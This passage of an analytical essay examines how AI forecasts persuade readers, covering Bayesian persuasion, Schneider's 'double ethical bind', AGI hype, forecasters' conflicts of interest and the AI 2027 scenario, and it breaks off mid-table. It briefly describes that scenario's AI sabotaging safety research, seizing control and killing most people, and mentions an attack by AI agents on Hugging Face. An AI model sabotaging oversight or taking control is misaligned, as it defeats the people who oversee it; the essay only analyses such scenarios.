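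The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that many such errors disappear when questions use frequencies, such as "how many people out of 100", instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, sympathizes with his approach but much less with his attempt to overturn the original findings. The remedy is awkward to apply to AI forecasts because 2030 will happen only once. But a scenario's author could ask readers to imagine 100 possible futures and say how many still follow the story after each step.

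Improbable scenarios can still be useful. Lifland defended detail because it produces specific hypotheses, and Tversky and Kahneman themselves wrote that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is feasible. *Telling Speculative Stories to Help Humans Imagine the Harms of Healthcare AI* (2025) tested a similar idea. Among participants who saw no story, three kinds of harm made up 79% of answers. Participants who read stories gave more varied answers, especially if they also discussed them interactively. The researchers measured variety by Shannon entropy, which rises as answers spread more evenly over more categories. It was 2.3 without a story, 2.9 with one, and 3.7 with discussion, which is like going from 5 equally common kinds of harm to about 8 and then 13. The experiment measured the range of harms people thought of. A hospital that wants to prepare for surprises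 may need such a list before it needs probabilities, but it can't take the probabilities from the story.

### Persuading a reader who makes no mistakes

Stories work partly because readers misjudge them, but selection can also sway a reader who reasons perfectly. Kamenica (2019) defines persuasion as influencing behaviour by providing information, so by this definition the same sentence can inform and persuade. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) worked out how much a Bayesian reader, who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires, can be persuaded. Their example is a prosecutor who chooses what to investigate and must report the full result to a judge. The numbers in that example also fit a choice about AI.

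An official puts the chance that a new AI model is dangerous at 30%, and will halt it if that chance reaches 50%. An author wants her to halt it whether or not it is dangerous. He can't lie or hide a result, but he can choose which test to run, and she knows how the test works. If he runs no test, she never halts a model. If he runs a perfect test, she halts 30% of them. He does best with a cruder test that every dangerous model fails and that three sevenths of safe models also fail. Out of 100 models, the results are:

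| | Fails the test | Passes the test | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Safe | 30 | 40 | 70 |
| Total | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Half of the models that fail are dangerous, so a failure raises her estimate that a model is dangerous to 50%, and she halts it. She halts 60 models out of 100, although she knows that only 30 are dangerous and that the author picked the test to get this result. He has told her nothing false, since each model he reports as failing did fail. He can't get her to halt more than 60, because if more safe models failed, a failure would leave her estimate below 50% and she would ignore it.

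The test doesn't change her average estimate. Her estimate is 50% after 60 of the tests and zero after the other 40, which averages out at the 30% she started with. The author has designed the test so that when it raises her estimate, it raises it just enough to make her act. She is also right no more often than she would be without the test. Without it, she would let every model through and be right about the 70 safe ones. With it, she is right about the 30 dangerous models she halts and the 40 safe ones she lets through, which is again 70. A perfect test would have made her right about all 100.

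A company that wants its model released would do best to run no test, because the official already lets models through at 30% and any informative test can only hurt the company. An observer who looks only for misleading tests would miss this kind of selection.

AI forecasters make a similar choice when they decide which analysis to do. Suppose a forecaster wants employers to hurry. Extrapolating AI's scores on coding tests may give an early date whether or not AI is about to transform office work, because high scores don't guarantee useful work. A study of whether firms that adopted AI produce more would better distinguish the two cases. The forecaster can commission the extrapolation instead and publish whatever it shows, without misreporting anything. Kamenica and Gentzkow apply their model to studies that a lobbying group funds to influence a well-meaning politician. *Bayesian persuasion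 with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) considers authors and readers who start from different beliefs, and mentions a drug company choosing which animal tests to perform first.

The model assumes that the author can't conceal a result once he knows it, but most authors can. Suppose there are five possible analyses, each of which always signals danger when the danger is real and gives a false alarm in 20% of safe cases, independently of the others. If the author runs one analysis and it signals danger, the official should raise her estimate from 30% to 68%. If he runs all five and publishes only one that signals danger, he will have a false alarm to publish in 67% of safe cases. The published alarm should then raise her estimate to only 39%, which is too low for her to act. The paper could be identical in both cases, so she can't judge it without knowing how many analyses he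 left out.

### Schneider's "double ethical bind"

Schneider's 1988 editorial was also about leaving things out, in his case doubts. He wrote that a twenty-second television slot might reach 50 million Americans but had no room for hedged statements. A year later he described the same conflict in an interview with *Discover*, and critics have quoted his words against him ever since. Schneider (1996) reprinted the whole statement, which follows.

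As scientists, he said, "we are ethically bound to the scientific method" and in effect promise to tell the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts". But he said scientists are also human beings who want a better world, and in this case that meant reducing the risk of a disastrous change in climate. To do that, they needed to win broad support and capture the public's imagination, which took "loads of media coverage". "So we have to offer up scary scenarios", he said, make simplified and dramatic statements, and "make little mention of any doubts we might have". He thought no formula could resolve this "double ethical bind". Each scientist had to decide on the right balance "between being effective and being honest", and he added, "I hope that means being both."

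The economist Julian Simon quoted part of this in the newsletter of the American Physical Society and added that scientists "should consider stretching the truth", which Schneider had never said. Simon later told the editor that the addition was an error. Schneider complained that critics who quoted his real words nearly always left out the last line. He said he had been expressing disdain for the sound bite, which forces the conflict on anyone who speaks to the popular media. ClimateSight's *The Schneider Quote* (2009) interprets the full statement the same way. According to Times Higher Education's *No grey areas in a green's world*, Schneider also claimed that he meant the passage about scary scenarios as a tongue-in-cheek caricature.

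The passage is hard to treat as only a joke, because in his 1988 editorial he soberly described the conflict as a trade-off "among worthy but conflicting values". The editorial also contradicts the charge that he recommended exaggeration. He wanted phrases that the public would understand and that would not damage the science too much, and he asked scientists to admit their values openly. His own solution was to compare the weather to dice, which takes a few seconds and includes the doubt. Greenhouse gases replace some of the cold faces with warm ones, so hot summers become more common, but nobody can tell from one hot summer whether the dice are loaded.

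The climate scientist Judith Curry made a more serious criticism in *Stephen Schneider and the “Double Ethical Bind” of Climate Change Communication* (2011). She argues that the bind arises only when scientists try to influence the public and policy, not when they explain their latest findings. She also warns that advocacy can backfire on both the scientist and the policy. She is right that trying to influence people adds pressure to be selective. Any speaker has to leave out caveats in a short interview, but only one who wants to persuade has a reason to drop the caveats that weaken the case and keep the rest. Curry also quotes the scholar Chris Russill, who worried that Schneider's way of handling uncertainty could extend scientists' authority to questions that the public now judges for itself.

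Schneider responded to that worry by telling audiences that "what to do" is a choice about values, whereas what can happen and how likely it is are scientific questions. In a television discussion that Curry reproduces, Schneider said that he did not take 10% risks with the planet's life-support system, and called this his personal view. He also advised scientists to write at several lengths, from editorials to books, so that anyone who wanted the caveats could find them. The longer versions help readers who look for them, but most people who hear an AI executive say "2028" on the radio will never see the probability distribution on a website. A time limit is also a weak excuse for leaving out all doubt, since "My best guess is 2030, but I could easily be ten years out" takes about four seconds to say.

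### "Deep hype" about artificial general intelligence

Schneider was concerned with individual speakers who leave out some of their doubts. Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that claims about AGI are persuasive because of their uncertainty. Ordinary hype promises results soon and usually fades when they don't arrive. "Deep hype" promises that AGI will transform civilisation at some indefinite date. That promise is nearly impossible to check now, so attention and investment can continue for much longer.

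The paper lists nine kinds of uncertainty that leave the promise of AGI unresolved. Four concern AGI itself: what it is, what it would be used for, when it will arrive and how it would make money. The other five concern its consequences for governance, the economy, relations between states, human survival and ethics. Company leaders and investors respond to these uncertainties with what the paper calls sociotechnical fictions, imagined technologies that audiences don't recognise as fiction because they seem to have the authority of science. Venture capitalists benefit when a promise stays large and unresolved, because they fund companies that have no profits yet but might grow enormously. Their funding then makes the promise look more credible.

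Some of the paper's examples fit this pattern well. In 2024 Altman wrote that superintelligence might be "a few thousand days" away, which could mean six years or more than ten. The paper also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined achieving AGI as making $100 billion in profits, which has little to do with what most people mean by the term. In April 2025 OpenAI raised up to $40 billion while researchers still disagreed about what AGI was.

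Belsunces Gonçalves calls this a theoretical paper, and its evidence is a series of quoted statements, so the causal claims still need testing. The theory also risks explaining too much. It counts utopian promises and warnings of extinction as parts of the same hype, along with near and distant dates, and support for regulation and opposition to it. If every possible statement about AGI counts as deep hype, no statement could be evidence against the theory. But the paper also makes more specific claims that could be proved wrong.

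Some of these promises can be checked, although the theory assumes they can't. Suleyman's 18-month deadline falls in August 2027, and OpenAI set a date for its research intern and then said what it had built. Such claims may be exaggerated, but they are ordinary hype at worst. The theory explains less as AI companies commit to more dates and measures.

Another claim is that changes in predicted dates often reflect funding cycles and competition. A researcher could test this by comparing when executives revised their forecasts with the timing of funding rounds, major technical results and revisions by forecasters with no financial stake. If volunteers on Metaculus moved their dates at the same times and by similar amounts, funding would explain little of the change. The claim would gain real support if executives moved their dates earlier mainly in the months before they raised money.

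The paper also says that talk of existential risk helps to attract investment and draws attention away from present problems. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) offers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted the investment and the resulting speed of development then made more people worry about existential risk. Records of when and why investors committed their money could help to decide between the two explanations. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment by Hoes and Gilardi in which reading about existential risk made people more concerned about catastrophe without making them less concerned about current harms. This is evidence against the idea that individual readers can worry more about one risk only by worrying less about another. But the experiment didn't study governments or funders, which have fixed budgets.

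The paper first describes the feasibility of AGI as controversial, but later makes its strongest claim, that AGI is "not technically feasible". Building a system that met an agreed definition of AGI would refute this claim, and no study of investors' motives could establish it.

### Experiments on readers

Few experiments have measured how AI forecasts affect readers, and their results give little support to the idea that a dramatic date changes minds. The largest on timelines is by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025) describes a randomised survey experiment with 2,440 American adults, which ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* dates to March 2024. Participants read different forecasts of when transformative AI would arrive, ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's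 *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), those who read the earlier dates became slightly more anxious about losing their jobs. The dates did not meaningfully change when participants expected job losses or how much they supported government responses such as retraining.

The model of the official and the tests may explain how anxiety could rise while support for policy stayed the same. A forecast changes a reader's decision only if it moves her past the point at which she would act. Someone who starts far below that point can become more worried and still want the same policies. Participants may also have disbelieved the forecast, which would be sensible given that it was a single paragraph in a survey.

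Specialists were no easier to persuade. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) reports an experiment in which people with at least a year of relevant work or master's-level knowledge of machine learning rated their agreement with various statements before and after a short reading. None of the readings changed their beliefs significantly. There may still have been a small effect that the experiment missed, and people who work on AI may have already seen the arguments.

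Personal stories may persuade people more than forecast dates do. In *The As-If Machine* (2026), some participants wrote a story with an AI system about how a policy problem could affect their own lives, while others read an expert's story or wrote about something unrelated. The paper reports that the personalised stories made distant risks feel close. The risks were cuts to science funding and attacks on satellites, so the result is only indirect evidence about AI forecasts. Each experiment aimed for 300 people per group, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.23 standard deviations. That is a small effect by the usual standards of psychology, but the experiments could still miss a smaller one that would matter in a close vote.

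These studies leave the effects of selection largely untested. A direct experiment could randomly assign each reader to see a probability distribution's most likely year, its median, the full table, or a detailed story that ends in the most likely year. Researchers would then ask everyone how likely the event is by 2035 and whether they would support a particular law. They would also need to ask again some weeks later, because a scenario that people discuss for months may affect them differently from a page they read once. The results still might not apply to the few officials and executives who can halt a training run, who may read a forecast with help from advisers.

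## Whether an author's interests count against a forecast

Readers who can't see what a forecaster left out often ask what the forecaster stands to gain. Michael Burry, the investor famous for betting against the American housing market before it crashed, questioned the motives of Amodei, Altman and others in September 2026, after they called for slower AI development. Tom's Guide's *The guy who predicted the housing crisis is calling B.S* reports that he called the push "self-serving". In his view, OpenAI and Anthropic profit when people believe their technology is extraordinarily powerful, and a slowdown would protect them from the Chinese and open-source developers who are catching up.

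Andrew Ng made a similar argument in the New Delhi speech in which he called talk of extinction ridiculous. According to NDTV Profit, he said that frightening claims get people talking about a company and "convince investors that maybe your technology is really powerful". They also help persuade governments to restrict free AI models, which threaten any company that has spent billions training its own.

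Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the AI industry, objects to grand claims more than to frightening ones. Altman and Musk had talked as if AI progress had already entered a runaway phase. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus tells readers not to take them seriously, partly because outlandish claims are practically part of a modern chief executive's job. He also gives reasons unrelated to motive, including that the executives had not defined "singularity" and that some employers who had boasted of replacing staff with AI were quietly hiring people again. Unlike Ng, Marcus thinks AI could get out of control if work on safety doesn't improve, so a reader can discount what executives say and still be worried.

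### From a motive to a discount

An author's interests justify a lower probability than the author gives only if three conditions hold. Alarming or grand forecasts must benefit the author, the benefit must change what the author says, and the change must be towards a higher probability.

The evidence that warnings benefit AI companies is mixed. Ten weeks after Hubinger put the chance of extinction above 10%, his employer, Anthropic, went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, according to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026). Alarm clearly hadn't driven investors away, but it may not have attracted them either, since they could judge the company by its products. Burry's case would be stronger if investors paid more for companies whose executives give warnings than for similar companies whose executives don't.

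Warnings can also hurt the companies that issue them. On Anthropic's first day of trading, protesters outside its headquarters demanded a ban on AI models that can build their own successors. Such a ban would hurt the company more than a free rival model would. A company that says its product might kill people also gives future plaintiffs evidence that it foresaw the harm. And people who run AI companies don't always want more rules. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave money to Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes strict AI regulation. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that Brockman later told staff he had no plans to give another $25 million. He could still welcome a rule that burdened only his competitors.

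It is harder to show that the benefit changes what authors say. Altman announced that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because the focus on safety made it an "ill-advised moment". Burry argued that the delay strengthened the story that AI is so powerful it needs extraordinary precautions. But if going public and delaying both count as signs of a marketing strategy, neither is evidence of one.

Some authors also held these views before they had a stake. In February 2015, months before he and others founded OpenAI, Altman wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. He can't have adopted that view to promote OpenAI, but his interests may affect when and how often he repeats it.

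Interests can lead people to publish lower forecasts as well as higher ones. Jacob Coxon wrote in the thread announcing his resignation, translated in the Turkish newspaper Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*, that many executives and senior researchers soften their language in the press to seem reasonable but admit their fears in private. Ng and Coxon could both be right if executives sound confident about AI's power when they talk to investors and calm about its dangers when they talk to everyone else. Comparing executives' private messages with their interviews from the same month would help show whether they do this.

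Even if every step holds, a motive can at worst make a warning worthless as evidence. It can't make the danger less likely than the reader thought before hearing the warning. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 5% chance that some danger is real. An engineer with nothing to gain would give a warning 60% of the time if the danger were real and 6% of the time if it were not, so her warning should raise the reader's estimate to about 34%. An executive would give the same warning 90% of the time in either case, so the executive's warning should leave the estimate at 5%. A motive doesn't show that the danger is "ridiculous", so Ng needs his argument about engineering to support that claim.

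Sceptics have interests too. NDTV Profit reports that Jensen Huang called the warnings "cheap" and "made up" while he ran Nvidia, which a slowdown would leave with unsold chips. (Zvi reports that he has since resigned.) Ng's businesses teach people to use AI, and he runs a fund that backs AI start-ups, which benefit from cheap models. In late 2025 Burry's fund disclosed options that would pay off if Nvidia's shares fell. Marcus has built much of his public reputation on doubting the industry. The computer scientist Wendy Hall, who advises the United Nations, has a less obvious stake, but she told the BBC that some of the alarm could be marketing ahead of the companies' stock market debuts.

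Campaigners for AI safety depend on the industry's success in a less obvious way. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, supports Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face. The next, much larger wave of such funding depends on the stock market listings of two AI companies. A safety group may therefore gain when AI companies' share prices rise, even while it campaigns to slow those companies down.

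An author's interest in rules that hurt rivals is a better reason to examine the rules than to doubt the forecast. Alvaro Bedoya, a former official at the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces American competition law, objects to letting large AI companies coordinate in ways that keep cheaper competitors out. His objection would hold even if every warning were sincere and accurate. In "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei asked for an exemption from competition law. The paper could be right about the danger and still propose a rule that mainly protects Anthropic, or it could propose a sensible rule while overstating the danger.

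### How much to subtract

A small extension of the Brier score shows how an interest can change a published figure. Let *q* again be the author's private belief and *p* the figure they publish. The expected penalty for publishing *p* can be written as

(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The author can do nothing about the second term, and the first is smallest when *p* = *q*. Now suppose the author also gains *k* for each unit of probability they report, measured on the same scale as the penalty. They will choose *p* to minimise

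(*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*) − *kp*

which happens at *p* = *q* + *k*/2. If the author believes 30% and *k* is 0.2, they publish 40%. Adding ten points costs 0.01 in accuracy and brings in 0.02. Going further would cost more than it gained.

| Author, who privately believes 30% | *k* | Published figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Executive whose company gains from alarm | 0.2 | 40% |
| Forecaster with no stake | 0 | 30% |
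| Chip seller who gains from calm | −0.2 | 20% |

Readers can recover the 30% by subtracting *k*/2, but only if they know *k*. Otherwise, they can't tell an honest forecast of 40% from an inflated 30%. The correction also fails near the top of the scale, because when *k* is 0.2, everyone whose true estimate is 90% or more publishes 100%.

If readers guess at *k* and subtract ten points from every AI executive's figure, they will believe 20% when an executive honestly says 30%. The executive would have to say 40% to convince them of 30%. Routine discounting therefore gives honest authors a reason to exaggerate, which is one argument for having authors disclose their stakes.

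The model assumes that somebody grades the forecast. In "Strategic Information Transmission" (1982), the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel studied what happens without grading, when statements are "cheap talk", meaning that the speaker can make them without penalty and nobody can check them. Suppose an author wants the reader's estimate to be ten points above his own, and the reader knows this. If she took his figures at face value, he would add ten points. If she subtracted ten, he would add twenty, and so on until the figures meant nothing.

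Crawford and Sobel showed that a vague statement can be credible when an exact one would not be. Suppose the reader at first thinks the author's estimate of a risk is equally likely to be anywhere from 0% to 100%, and he wants her to believe a figure ten points higher than his own. He can credibly say only two things, "the risk is low" when his estimate is below 30% and "the risk is high" when it is above. She then takes "low" to mean about 15% and "high" to mean about 65%. An author who believes 25% would like her to think 35%, which is closer to 15% than to 65%, so he has no reason to say "high". If the gap were only two points, he could credibly use five grades of risk. If it were 25 points or more, she could learn nothing from what he said.

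When an executive gives a newspaper a precise probability or date, it is usually cheap talk of this kind. Readers may learn from "15%" that the executive thinks the risk is substantial, but probably little more.

### Forecasters with conflicts of interest in other fields

Forecasters can distort their figures even when they don't care whether the figures are high or low. In "Rational Bias in Macroeconomic Forecasts" (1999), David Laster, Paul Bennett and In Sun Geoum considered economists whose employers want publicity as well as accuracy. Suppose ten forecasters agree that growth next year has a 60% chance of being 2%, a 20% chance of being 1% and a 20% chance of being 3%. Those who are right share the publicity equally. If all ten say 2%, each expects 6% of the publicity, but a forecaster who switches to 3% has a 20% chance of getting all of it. Forecasters stop switching when six say 2%,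 two say 1% and two say 3%, because each then expects 10%. At that point, four of the ten are publishing a figure they think is probably wrong.

Laster and colleagues tested this on twenty years of American growth forecasts from the Blue Chip Economic Indicators survey. The average forecast was more accurate than almost every individual forecaster's, yet many forecasters gave predictions far from it. How far they differed from the average depended on the kind of firm they worked for, and those with the most to gain from publicity differed most.

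Concern for reputation can have the opposite effect. In "The Strategy of Professional Forecasting", Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen (2006) modelled forecasters who want to look well informed. Suppose everyone expects growth of 2%, and a forecaster's own equally reliable data point to 4%. Her honest forecast is 3%. If she publishes it, readers who take forecasts at face value will infer that her data pointed to 4%. Since she expects growth of 3%, her data would then probably look one point off. If she publishes 2.5% instead, readers will infer that her data pointed to 3%, which matches the growth she expects. She therefore moves her forecast towards what everyone already thinks. Ottaviani and Sørensen also found that forecasters exaggerate their differences in a contest that only one of them can win. An AI researcher who wants colleagues to think her sensible may understate an unusual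 belief, while a commentator competing for attention may overstate it.

The best evidence on financial conflicts comes from stock analysts. Investment banks earn fees from the companies whose shares their analysts rate, so they have a reason to be positive. Brad Barber, Reuven Lehavy and Brett Trueman (2007) compared the banks' recommendations with those of independent research firms from 1996 to 2003. Shares that the independent firms recommended buying outperformed the banks' picks by an average of 0.031% a day, or almost 8 percentage points a year. But a bank's analyst needs a strong reason to say something that the bank's clients won't like, and the banks' hold and sell advice was better than the independent firms' by almost 4.5 percentage points a year.

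Investors differed in how well they allowed for this. Ulrike Malmendier and Devin Shanthikumar (2007) found that large traders bought after "strong buy" recommendations, did nothing after "buy" and sold after "hold". They discounted the recommendations even more when the analyst's bank had handled the company's share sales. Small traders took the words literally. The large traders could learn how much to discount because analysts had made thousands of recommendations whose results anyone could look up. Nobody has a comparable record for forecasts of AGI, though a reader could compile one for executives' short-term promises, such as Musk's claim, mentioned by Marcus, that AGI would arrive by 2025.

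The analysts' results suggest giving more weight to statements that go against the speaker's interest. On Burry's theory, Hubinger's 10% forecast is a way of advertising how powerful Anthropic's technology is. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, also reports his remark that the company has no plan yet, which is much harder to see as advertising. But the lack of a plan is an argument for funding alignment research, which is Hubinger's field.

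Ho, a former OpenAI researcher, is a similar case. Fortune (2026) quotes him saying that OpenAI shares he can't yet sell are a "huge proportion" of his net worth. In the same article, he describes how hard it is for AI laboratories to escape a costly race, a criticism that could lower the value of his shares. But he had also just started a company, and the interview gave it publicity.

### What surveys show about people inside and outside the field

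If interests strongly affected AI forecasts, people with more at stake should give different answers from people with less. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large panels of forecasters, reported that its median expert expected much less AI progress than the heads of the leading AI companies did. It found no systematic differences among the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy professionals. The gap between the experts and the company heads fits Marcus's argument. But it could also exist because the heads have seen unreleased models, or because someone who expected slow progress would probably not have founded an AI company.

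AI insiders are more optimistic than outsiders in some comparisons and more worried in others. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2025, 56% of AI specialists and 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next twenty years. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an outstanding record on earlier questions, gave 0.38%.

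The superforecasters did worse than the experts on one of the tournament's short-term questions, even though they had no career in AI to protect and readers might reasonably have trusted them more for that reason. The question was whether an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, and it happened in July 2025. This result doesn't show who is right about extinction, because the Institute found no relationship between forecasters' accuracy on the short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risk.

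The experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed in more than their stakes. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members worry about AI, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Similarly, people who expect AGI soon have more reason to attend a conference about it. In a survey conducted in 2012 and 2013 by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median date for human-level machine intelligence was 2040 among participants at AGI conferences and 2050 among the most-cited AI researchers.

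This kind of selection can produce a large gap even if nobody changes their mind for money. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 computer scientists believe AGI will arrive within ten years, and that AI laboratories hire 30 of those 100 but only 27 of the other 900. Just over half of the laboratories' staff will then hold a view that a tenth of the field holds. Because the 30 held this belief before they were hired, their salaries don't explain it, and their agreement isn't evidence that they learned something inside the laboratories. Researchers could separate selection from changes of mind after joining by asking the same people for their forecasts before they join a company and a year or two afterwards.

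Insiders may still know things that outsiders don't. The magazine Prospect complains that journalists asked few questions about where Coxon's and Hubinger's views came from, and assumed that the people making the technology know best. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender's call for "many different kinds of expertise". The complaint is fair for some claims but not for others. Someone who trains AI models has better evidence than an outsider about what next year's model will be able to do. But whether a hostile AI could defeat a government also depends on subjects such as military logistics and electricity supply, and an AI researcher may know no more about those than a well-informed journalist does.

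### What people have given up

Forecasters can answer a charge of self-interest by giving up something that nobody would give up for a belief they didn't hold. Economists call this a costly signal. It can show that a forecaster is sincere, meaning that *p* is close to *q*, but it can't show that *q* is accurate. In 2011 a retired New York transport worker spent about $140,000 of his savings on advertisements saying that Judgement Day would come on 21 May. He was plainly sincere, but his forecast was wrong.

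Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the team behind *AI 2027*, left OpenAI in 2024. At the time, the company asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and people who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, and later wrote on an online forum that his shares were probably worth about 85% of everything his family had. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said that it had never cancelled anyone's earned shares and wouldn't do so, and Kokotajlo confirmed that he still had his. His refusal is still good evidence of sincerity, because he expected to lose the shares when he made the decision.

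Kokotajlo's sacrifice shows he was sincere about less than his admirers sometimes suggest. He wrote at the time that he wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, but wasn't yet sure what he would want to say. Someone who expected AGI in 2060 and distrusted the company's managers might have made the same sacrifice for the same reason. Kokotajlo has also moved his forecast dates several times since, so his sacrifice can't have been evidence for all of them.

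The agreements also affected what the public heard. Fortune (2024) quotes another former employee, Jacob Hilton, who signed only to keep his shares. His agreement forbade him even to reveal that it existed. Before 2024, anyone reassured by how few former employees criticised OpenAI had no way to know that some of those employees could lose a great deal of money by speaking.

Coxon gave up less than some headlines implied. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before he would have received his first shares. He hasn't said what those shares would have been worth. Coxon told Mills that he no longer had anything to gain from "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". But he still had shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. If Burry is right that alarm raises the value of AI companies, Coxon's warning could have made him richer.

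At Stanford in November, the political scientist Robert Reich asked Coxon why he didn't give those shares up. Coxon replied, "I like money, bro," and agreed that it was "blood money", according to NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*. He also said he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. According to The Standard, after some public ridicule he committed to giving the full value to AI safety organisations, which he didn't name. So far this is a promise, and he made it two months after his warning, so it is weak evidence of why he gave the warning.

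Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, values the pledge at $112 billion, which would leave the founders about $28 billion, and notes that the amount depends on the share price. If they honor the pledge, they will keep only a fifth of any gain from a rise in the shares, which weakens the selfish motive to exaggerate. But a founder who wants to give as much as possible still has a motive to exaggerate, because a higher share price would make the gift larger. Some critics doubt the company's generosity. Boston 25 News' *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans* quotes Marcus as saying "Anthropic is playing games here" in response to the company's plan to put 5% of its shares into a public benefit fund.

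A public bet can also eventually provide evidence of accuracy. At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, about ten difficult tasks, such as writing a book good enough to win a Pulitzer Prize. If AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. If it can't, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses. In money terms, Brundage would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even, so his side of the bet is a bold forecast. Anyone who thought his chance was lower could have taken Marcus's side, so Marcus could have accepted those terms while thinking he would probably lose. By Marcus's own count, AI could do no more than two of the tasks when he wrote about the singularity.

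Both men could afford to lose, and the bet gave each of them publicity. A larger stake would be a better test of sincerity, but it would also give the forecaster a new interest. Leopold Aschenbrenner, for example, runs an investment fund based on his own AI forecasts, so he has money at stake and a reason to want other investors to share his beliefs.

Betting on extinction is harder, because anyone who correctly predicted it could never collect. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for two decades, got around this by having Caplan pay first. He gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky will pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if people are still living on the Earth's surface on 1 January 2030. The terms resemble even odds on the end of the world, but they also match a thirteen-year loan at about 5.5% interest above inflation, which someone short of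 cash might accept without expecting the world to end.

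## AI 2027 and AI 2040: a prediction and a recommendation by the same team

Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his OpenAI shares is good evidence that he is sincere, but a sincere forecaster still has to choose a year, a title and an ending. His team at the AI Futures Project has made those choices for two long scenarios: *AI 2027* (April 2025), which it called a prediction, and *AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026), which it called a recommendation. Mostly the same people wrote both, so comparing them is a rough test of how much difference the label makes.

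### The story and its stated purpose

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells the story of OpenBrain, an invented American company whose AI systems are close to doing all of its programming by early 2027. China steals one of its models. OpenBrain's systems then speed up their own improvement, and within about a year they are far better than the best humans at every intellectual task. Staff notice signs that the AI is sabotaging safety research, someone leaks a memo to The New York Times, and a committee of officials and executives votes on whether to slow down. In the "race" ending, the company doesn't slow down, the AI gradually takes control, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the "slowdown" ending, the company switches to a safer method and, with some luck, keeps control.

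The team writes on the front page of AI 2027 that the scenario "is not a recommendation or exhortation" and that its "goal is predictive accuracy". In a footnote, the team notes that people sometimes mix prediction and recommendation in the hope of creating a self-fulfilling prophecy, but it denies doing this and writes, "we hope that what we depict does not come to pass". In the next paragraph, however, the team says it hopes to start a broad conversation about "how to steer toward positive futures".

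These aims are compatible, since someone who wants to change course benefits from an accurate forecast of where the present course leads. But a wish to influence readers can still affect how a team presents its forecast. Lifland told the podcast host Daniel Filan that the team wrote a story partly because stories reach a wide audience and feel "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. It wrote a second ending partly to show what success might require, and partly because a single ending might make the team seem more confident than it was. It also tried for some time to write a good ending that didn't depend on solving the safety problem in a few months, but couldn't make one realistic. The slowdown ending is therefore the best outcome the team could make plausible from those premises, and the team wouldn't recommend it as a plan.

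### How 2027 got into the title

Lifland wrote a first draft of AI 2027 in early 2024, when Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027. By publication, Kokotajlo's median had moved to 2028, but Lifland said that changing the year in a nearly finished draft would have taken a lot of work. The other team members had even later medians. Lifland's was 2031, and he saw a roughly 20% chance of AI advancing as fast as in the scenario. He explained in an online discussion that the scenario was meant to represent Kokotajlo's view, because giving one person the final say seemed better than writing by committee.

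Most of this account describes inertia, but Lifland also mentioned a reason to do with persuasion. He gave some weight to the importance of telling people that things could get extreme very soon. He wasn't sure this had made any difference, and he said the team had not explicitly considered how well the date would spread. The admission is probably honest, since it doesn't help him. It also shows how hard it can be for forecasters themselves to tell afterwards whether a wish to persuade affected a choice.

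The team chose the title later, using a survey. Kokotajlo's first choice was "What 2027 Looks Like", because he saw the project as a sequel to his 2021 essay "What 2026 Looks Like". His second was "Crunchtime 2027" and his third was "What Superintelligence Looks Like". Discussions had already convinced him that the title should be short and contain the number 27. He later thought that only his third choice would have been better than "AI 2027", though its proposed web address, superintelligence2027.com, still included the year.

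Lifland recalled that the team expected far fewer readers than it got, so it put much of its effort into attracting them, within limits such as having to disclose uncertainty. A short title with a year in it suits that purpose, but some people see the title and never see the disclosures.

### What the most likely year leaves out

In this invented distribution for the arrival of AGI, 2027 is the most likely single year:

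| Year of arrival | Probability | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2026 | 8% | 8% |
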